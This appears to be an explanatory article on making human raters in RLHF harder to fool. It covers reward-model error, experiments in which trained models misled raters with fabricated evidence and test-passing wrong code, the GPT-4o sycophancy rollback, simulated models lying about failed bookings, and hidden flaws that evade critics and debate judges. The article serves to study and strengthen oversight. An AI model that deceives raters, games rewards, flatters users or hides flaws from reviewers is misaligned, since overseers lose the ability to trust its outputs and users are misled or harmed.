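# Making human raters harder to fool in preference training: AI critiques, expertise, time and quality checks

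## How human ratings become a training signal

Preference training uses human judgments of an AI model's outputs to train the model. Paid raters (also called labelers, annotators or contractors) compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward, and in RLHF that reward comes indirectly from raters' preferences. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers rely on it where nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, as with tone, tact or the right amount of detail in a summary.

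Training rewards the rater's approval, so the model being trained (the policy) can gain either by doing the task better or by producing outputs that merely look better to the rater. An exploit is a kind of output that earns approval it would not get from a judge who knew the truth. The opportunity for exploits depends on the rating process.

### From a comparison to a score

Having people score everything a policy does would be impractical, because a reinforcement learning run can need thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by training a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the rater. The reward model learns from a modest number of human comparisons and then scores the policy's outputs automatically. In the paper's experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, raters compared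 pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds over each pair, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and the rater only had to recognize a backflip, without knowing how to program one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and their method became the standard one. They used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so rankings on some 33,000 prompts gave the researchers many comparisons for the reward model. In the last stage, the policy answered prompts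 from a pool of 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to favor higher-scoring answers, so human judgment affected this stage only through the reward model.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

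P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

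Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. If many raters judge a single pair and a share p of them prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap r_A − r_B is ln(p / (1 − p)).

To limit how far training optimizes the score, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy gave an answer much more probability than the fine-tuned GPT-3 did. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, training can move the policy far from the starting model to find outputs that score well, so optimization pressure is high.

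### True quality, the rater's verdict and the reward model's score

This procedure doesn't directly measure whether an answer is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused quantities. True quality is what the developer wants, for example that a program works. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The rater's verdict is one person's judgment, made in limited time. The reward model's score is an automatic imitation of that verdict, and the policy's training uses only this score.

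Raters' verdicts differ from true quality, first of all, because people make mistakes. Raters in a hurry take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Even careful raters can lack information. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted.

The score differs from the verdict because the reward model learns imperfectly from a limited sample. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, 72.6%. These figures are averages over ordinary outputs, but reinforcement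 learning can lead the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, a problem that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists under distribution shift. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) because an accident of reward-model training gives those tokens high scores.

The fix depends on whether an exploit fools only the reward model or the rater as well. Raters will reject a string of repeated rare tokens, for example, and their new comparisons will correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But if an exploit also fools the rater, new comparisons will only reinforce it. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce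 the rater's mistake. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

Both sources of error widen the gap between true quality and the score. The result is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising during training while quality, measured some other way, rises and then falls. Lambert considers this unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned stand-in for the goal.

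### Random error and systematic error

Raters make many mistakes, but random ones do less harm than one might expect. Suppose that answer A is right, answer B is wrong, and raters pick B by mistake 20% of the time. Then the probability p that a rater prefers A is 0.8, and the learned gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, in favor of A. Flawless raters would have produced a larger gap, but the sign is still right, so training favors A. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the choice.

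Now suppose B is a polished answer with a hidden flaw, and 60% of raters prefer it. The reward model correctly fits these ratings, so it learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this preference for fluent wrong answers confidence bias and lists it among the common errors in preference data, along with a bias toward longer answers.

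Collecting more labels measures the raters' mistaken preference more precisely but doesn't correct it. With 100 labels, that 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so chance could still hide the preference. With 10,000 labels, the uncertainty falls to one point. Majority voting doesn't correct the mistake either. If five independent raters judge each pair, the rate of random slips in the majority verdict falls from 20% to about 6%, but the preference for the polished wrong answer rises from 60% to 68%.

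Reinforcement learning then magnifies any gap. Under the penalty described above, the best attainable policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.1, for example, a policy that began by giving A and B equally often would end up giving B about 58 times as often as A, from a 60–40 split among raters. Real training runs stop short of that optimum but move toward it.

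Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent rating errors centered on a stable target average out as the dataset grows, whereas a consistent bias in one direction remains and can enter the reward model. They suggest that the strain of annotation work might cause such a bias by shifting the judgments of everyone who works under the same conditions. They have no data for this hypothesis yet, but the point about averaging does not depend on it.

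Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right, because independent mistakes lower agreement but falling for the same trick does not. Two raters who each made independent mistakes on 16% of comparisons would agree on about 73% of them, roughly the figure that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

Random error still weakens the training signal. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the right answer, which gives a learned gap of ln 9, about 2.2. If coin flips replace half the labels, the share for the right answer falls to 70% (half of 90% plus half of 50%), and the gap shrinks to ln(7/3), about 0.85. The right answer still leads, but it takes more labels to establish the lead, and training favors it less strongly.

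It is hard to say how much of the error in real datasets is random and how much is systematic. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a crude test of the total error. The researchers reversed the human labels that a model disputed in two public datasets, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and 20% in TL;DR (summaries), and trained policies on the original and altered versions. Reversing the labels raised the policy's win rate against a baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The reversals apparently fixed more mistakes than they introduced, though the gain on TL;DR was slight.

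### Where human judgment enters training in 2026

AI models now do much of the rating work that people did in 2022. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip preferences and reward answers that pass an automatic check.

People's direct comparisons are still used. According to Lambert, leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. His rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-made preference data "low-noise and high-bias". That is a good reason to keep people involved, since the arithmetic above shows that averaging reduces noise but not bias. But the rule assumes that raters can tell a good answer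 from a bad one, and when a flaw is well hidden, their errors become bias too.

People also write the criteria that AI models use to judge answers. A rubric is a list of requirements for the answer to one prompt. A judge model checks the answer against each item, and the combined result becomes the reward. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six experts in travel planning and research writing wrote rubrics in which every item had to be a single assertion that could be verified by itself, with an explicit condition for passing. *APTER* (2026) uses a judge model with expert-grounded rubrics, and human annotations can replace or calibrate the judge's scores where they exist.

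AI models can also write rubrics, but apparently less reliably. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applies both. An expert's mistake also has wider effects in a rubric than in a comparison. One bad comparison is one data point among thousands, whereas a criterion missing from a rubric affects every answer the policy tries for that prompt.

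Human labels are also used to train and test AI graders. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained graders that write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. They used 12,000 comparisons with human-written critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. The written critiques matter because a grader choosing between two answers can easily be right for bad reasons, and training on the verdict alone would reinforce them.

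Checks on training with automatic scores often have to rely on a small amount of human work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the authors scored the outputs from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the AI judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same rubrics as the judge, so the comparison would not have revealed a flaw in the rubrics themselves. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on automatically generated rubrics and then evaluated with expert-written rubrics for 500 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

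People can judge wrongly in all these roles, and developers have several ways to make that rarer. They can choose raters who know the subject, pay them in a way that rewards care over speed, and give them more time for each judgment. They can mix in gold questions, which have known answers, to identify raters who do poorly. They can also give raters a critique written by another AI model, called a critic, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) did for computer code. Repeated ratings already cancel out many random mistakes at little cost. A polished wrong answer that 60% of raters prefer is harder to correct, because the learned reward will rank it lower only if these measures bring that share below half.

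## Evidence that training can teach a model to fool its raters

Raters' preference for polished wrong answers does little harm unless training leads the model to produce them. Testing this means training a policy in the usual way, having people judge its outputs from before and after training, and comparing their verdicts with the ground truth, the correct verdict established independently of the raters. Wen and colleagues did this with 150 hours of human evaluation, and their results are the most direct evidence that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to fool people. A later re-examination of their code found serious faults in the training, so the result needs careful interpretation.

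### The reading and programming experiments

The first task, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept only two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. In the second task, APPS, the policy wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which run the program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

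Both policies were small, with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

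The raters were better than typical crowdworkers. The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial round that exposed people who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Reading raters had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. No rater knew whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

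| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, also rose. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. On the reading task, raters who had the passage accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with the half they would have accepted by flipping a coin.

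The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. Raters also didn't put in less effort. Reading raters used their full three minutes before and after training, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A control experiment suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase. When the researchers trained the policies on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the false-accept rate rose much less.

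### How the outputs misled people

On the reading task, the policy invented evidence even before training, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it was more plausible. In one case, the policy defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The policy also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer. Before training, an argument might start by defending option A and end by defending B, which exposed the error. The trained policy defended one side consistently and used subtler fallacies.

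In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were suited to getting past the checks raters used. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen these tests and training had rewarded it only for passing the two easiest official ones. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on testing instead. They also contained fewer of the obvious hazards that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

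Fabricated evidence also turns up in models not trained for such an experiment. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training (the stage that includes preference training) and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models. A simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. On whether the reward is the cause, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since a model that has learned to follow instructions might also invent sources when asked for some. The study also had no human raters, so it identifies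 a plausible way to fool them but doesn't show that people fall for it.

### Faults in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but became suspicious while repeating it. They reproduced the training result for the reading task with the general reward model, where the score rose while accuracy slipped. But in each run, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

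The code had cut every story to roughly its first 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and for about 86 to 88% of the stories it was not. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, making arguments sound better was almost the only way to raise the score.

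Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required a newer policy model, Llama 3.1, that can handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, the effect disappeared, and accuracy rose along with the score during training, from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing information, but their own evidence doesn't fully support this. In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose as accuracy fell. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have mattered too, and they didn't test which. That pattern is also a poor proxy for the original finding, which was that people approved of more answers while correctness stayed flat. A policy with accuracy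 near chance could still have become more convincing without showing the pattern.

Only a human study could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one. They also didn't test the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming policy with corrected code. They found that the programming setup cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the stronger half of the evidence, though it comes from ten raters.

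### The original authors' reply

The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong (2025) includes a reply from the original authors. They describe their trained policy as a model organism, an AI system built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it, and say the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They never prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional, since human preference models can be exploited too.

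They also defend the setup as realistic, pointing out that popular training software truncates long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier research behind this design had help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentions that the story was missing. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss what this means.

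The reply is persuasive about intent but less so about the size of the effect, because a developer who noticed that the policy had no access to most of the story would fix that before training. But the critique doesn't affect the evidence from the raters, who had the passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers.

### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But they note that the known cases in real products came from user feedback, and they doubt that the experiment reveals much about annotator feedback in standard RLHF. Annotators follow instructions and usually judge answers to someone else's question, while users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own and often have a stake in being told they were right.

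The best-known production case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). This was an early assessment and several things changed at once, so it is unknown how much the click-based reward contributed.

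Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

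Simulations suggest that user feedback can teach a model worse habits than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the reply before finding out. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in users whose background suggested they were gullible, even when they made up only 2% of the population. It treated everyone else properly, so paid raters who sampled its conversations would mostly find good advice. *RLHS* (2025) also concerns feedback given too early. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real usefulness of the answers fell, and using ratings given with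 simulated hindsight reduced the problem.

However, annotators may also prefer an answer that supports the user, or share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took prompts in which the user held a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, designers can avoid part of the problem by having someone other than the prompt's author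 rate the answers.

### What a designer should assume

The evidence about human raters is strong enough to base plans on. Screened and trained raters given three minutes accept some wrong answers more often than not, and competent programmers who run their own tests accept nearly half of the wrong programs that some models write. More time might lower these figures, but three to ten minutes is already generous for much preference data.

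It is much less certain how often ordinary training produces such outputs. The increases of 18 to 24 points come from setups with known faults, which Chandna and colleagues think probably inflated them significantly. Nobody in this dispute has shown raters the outputs of the repaired training process. A designer can reasonably treat these figures as a stress test of what happens when conditions favor deception, but not as a forecast for a well-run process.

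In the repaired run, the policy could do the task and the reward model had the evidence to check it, and training improved accuracy. This suggests that exploits have the greatest advantage when the policy can't succeed honestly or nobody can recognize when it has. Some of these cases are mistakes that a designer can easily find by checking that the policy, the raters and the reward model all receive the material they need. Others are inherent in the task. A rater with ten minutes to assess a long legal brief is in much the same position as the reward model without the story, and improving the code won't help.

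A measure that catches only some flaws can still help. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues implies that, when optimization pressure is low, the effect of training depends on the average strength of the raters' preferences, expressed as log-odds. Suppose raters prefer the wrong answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds for the wrong answer is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors the right answers even though raters usually prefer the wrong ones. Under stronger pressure this protection can fail, because a few wrong answers with very high scores can dominate the policy's output.

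Developers can't detect this problem from approval rates alone. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and training leaves its accuracy unchanged but raises the false-accept rate as it did in the programming experiment. Raters would then approve about 144 wrong outputs instead of 89. The approval rate would rise by 5.5 percentage points, which a developer without ground truth would reasonably take for progress.

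## Whether checking stays easier than producing when flaws are hidden

Every way of strengthening raters relies on judging an answer being easier than producing it. Otherwise, raters would have to be at least as capable as the model being trained, and extra time or AI-written critiques would help only for a while. Researchers disagree about how often judging is easier, partly because "checking" can mean several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

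### The argument over evaluation and generation

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the assumption that checking is easier than producing in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), mostly with everyday examples. Football spectators can tell who is winning even if they play badly. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

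The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of papers (0.75² + 0.25²). The committees could also agree because both missed the same weaknesses.

The formal version of the argument comes from complexity theory. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those where it can quickly check a proposed solution. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. But NP contains only problems with a quick check by definition, so we can't infer from the conjecture how many of the tasks people give AI models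 are easier to check than to do. Some tasks are harder to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the assumption. The title refers to Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training and whose view is close to Leike's. Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem with outsourced code, because the client can't easily tell whether it does what they want or has security holes. Describing what they want precisely enough for a verification tool may take as much work as writing the program.

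Wentworth has no systematic data and concedes that a proper test would be costly. One reader replied that anyone who does enough research can find a possible improvement to any product, but that this doesn't make the product a bad purchase. Another pointed out that a reviewer can send back code that is too hard to follow. The dangerous case is code that the reviewer confidently misjudges.

Leike and Wentworth are largely describing different properties of a product. People can judge the properties they know to look for and can observe, so producers compete on those. Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as an exception. Buyers can't measure the active ingredient without a laboratory, so low-quality products often flood the market. Raters are in the same position whenever an answer's quality depends on something they can't observe in the time they have.

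### Recognizing, finding and ruling out flaws

A programmer can confirm a bug in a 500-line program in minutes if someone points to the faulty line and supplies an input that makes the program fail. Finding the same bug without help could mean reading and testing the whole program. Confirming that a program has no bugs is harder still, because the reviewer has to rule out every possible one.

When a critic searches for the flaw, the rater only has to decide whether the objection is valid. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes this advantage in terms of complexity theory. Ordinary RLHF rewards an answer that a person can verify, while training with critiques rewards an answer if no critic can raise an objection that a person would accept. This allows people to supervise harder tasks, because they only have to judge one objection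 at a time.

But the guarantee assumes a critic that finds every valid objection. With a real critic, a lack of objections is evidence that the output is correct, but not proof. If 30% of outputs are wrong, and the critic catches 86.5% of these and never raises a false alarm, 5.5% of the outputs it passes are still wrong. Fixing each reported flaw and asking for another critique doesn't solve this, because the process stops when the critic has no more objections, even if the program still has bugs.

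### Flaws selected for being hard to find

The 86.5% catch rate is an average over the flaws that the policy currently produces, and training can change the mix. Suppose nine in ten wrong outputs have an obvious flaw, which the critic catches 95% of the time, and the rest have a subtle flaw, which it catches 10% of the time. If training leads the policy to produce wrong outputs in the proportions that got past the critic, two thirds of them will have subtle flaws, and the catch rate will fall to 38%. After another such round it will be 12%, even though the critic is still as good at catching each type of flaw as it was at the start. If 30% of all outputs are still wrong at that point, 27% of the outputs that pass the critic will be wrong too. Training that also made the policy more accurate would do less damage, but the catch rate measured before training would still be misleading.

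People can also hide flaws on purpose. The Underhanded C Contest, which ran on and off from 2005, invited programmers to write short, readable C programs that looked innocent but secretly misbehaved. The 2015 contest asked for nuclear disarmament inspection software that compared a warhead's scan with a reference but sometimes reported a false match. In the winning entry, one file treated the scan data as 64-bit numbers and another treated them as 32-bit numbers, because the same type name had two definitions. Each file looked correct by itself. A programmer who knows the trick can confirm it quickly, but finding it requires considering every interaction between the files.

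The contest shows why hidden flaws favor the producer, because a reviewer has to check every place where the producer could have hidden one. Leike acknowledges this limit to his argument, giving the example of training code that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this method would miss the backdoor. Leike suggests that if reviewers can't safely run a program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

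This can happen without the policy having any intention to hide flaws. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a crude reward was enough to cause it.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A critic may also fail to report a flaw that the same model can detect. Saunders and colleagues, whose critiques helped raters find about 50% more flaws, looked for such cases by training each model to answer questions, predict whether an answer was flawed, and write critiques. They then compared these abilities on a common scale. G, for generator, is the average quality of the model's answers. D, for discriminator, is the average quality when the model writes two answers and its own prediction of flaws decides which to keep. C, for critique, is the quality when the model criticizes both answers and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism. The differences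 between these scores measure different things:

- The GD gap (D minus G) measures whether the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones.
- The GC gap (C minus G) measures whether its critiques give people enough information to choose the better answer.
- The CD gap (D minus C) measures how much better the model is at detecting poor answers than at explaining to a person what is wrong with them.

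The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap can be negative because a person checks the critiques, so the model can raise objections it has little confidence in. On summaries, the CD gap was about the same for small and large models.

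One reason for a positive gap is that a model can predict flaws from statistical cues that don't explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the writing style of a contractor whose summaries are often flawed, without identifying the flaw in a particular summary. Similarly, people can instantly tell a cat from a dog but struggle to explain how.

The discriminator, like a reward model, can inherit the mistakes in its human labels, which is a reason to keep the critiques rather than train the policy on the discriminator's verdicts alone. If nobody knows about a certain kind of security hole, raters will label vulnerable code as safe. A critique could still describe the hole and let a person confirm it.

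These measurements are limited because the standard of quality for summaries was the raters' own judgment, and the same research showed that raters miss flaws. Leike found the CD gap surprisingly small, and his team struggled to reproduce it clearly in toy tasks or in a code dataset made for the purpose. But the gap didn't shrink in larger models, which worried him. All of this evidence comes from 2022 models, so it shows that the gap can exist but is little help in estimating its size in current critics.

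### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Sometimes an ideal explanation isn't available because nobody can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They discovered it while testing debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters in these tests were people, but the method is intended for AI models. A debater breaks an argument into steps, the opponent attacks one, and they repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough to judge.

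Let N be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that N isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater nevertheless claims that N is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and makes an argument with 1,000 steps, each claiming that one range contains no factor of N. If every step were true, N would be prime. In fact, 999 steps are true, and one is false because its range contains the smaller factor.

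The honest debater knows that one of the steps is false, but neither debater knows which one. Finding the range that contains a factor, and then narrowing it, would amount to factoring N, which no one has the computing power to do. A judge who picked ten steps at random would have a 1% chance of including the false one, and would still need to find the factor to see that the step was false.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are correct. A dishonest opponent can respond to an honest argument of 1,000 true steps by insisting that it must contain a mistake. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 37% sure that all the steps are true (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37).

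Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust the argument. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a relevant-sounding subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats this with other subclaims. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many false assumptions, without knowing which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors.

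Raters who work with a critic can face the same problem. A critic might correctly judge that a long financial analysis reaches the wrong conclusion but be unable to find the faulty step. The rater then has nothing specific to check and must decide whether to trust the critic's judgment.

### Replacing the search with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim, states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. In the last round, a human judges a simple claim directly. The prover scores by correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will differ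 from the estimator's later ones or from the human verdict.

In the prime number example, suppose the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. It therefore gives each "no factor here" claim a 90% chance of being true, while still rejecting the overall claim that N is prime. If the prover then divides one range into ten smaller ones, the estimator gives each new claim a 99% chance, and in the next round 99.9%. Since the prover can't guess the factor's location better than chance, it can't find a probability that is noticeably wrong, and its false argument earns almost no reward.

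The main theorem establishes completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument can guarantee a minimum expected score, whatever the estimator does. Soundness means that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power limits the prover's average score roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right. A prover therefore does best by answering correctly.

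An argument is suitable only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all of q steps to be true, ρ equals q, because an error in any one step can overturn it. The minimum score for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds, so it is tiny for very unstable arguments. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects a correct answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

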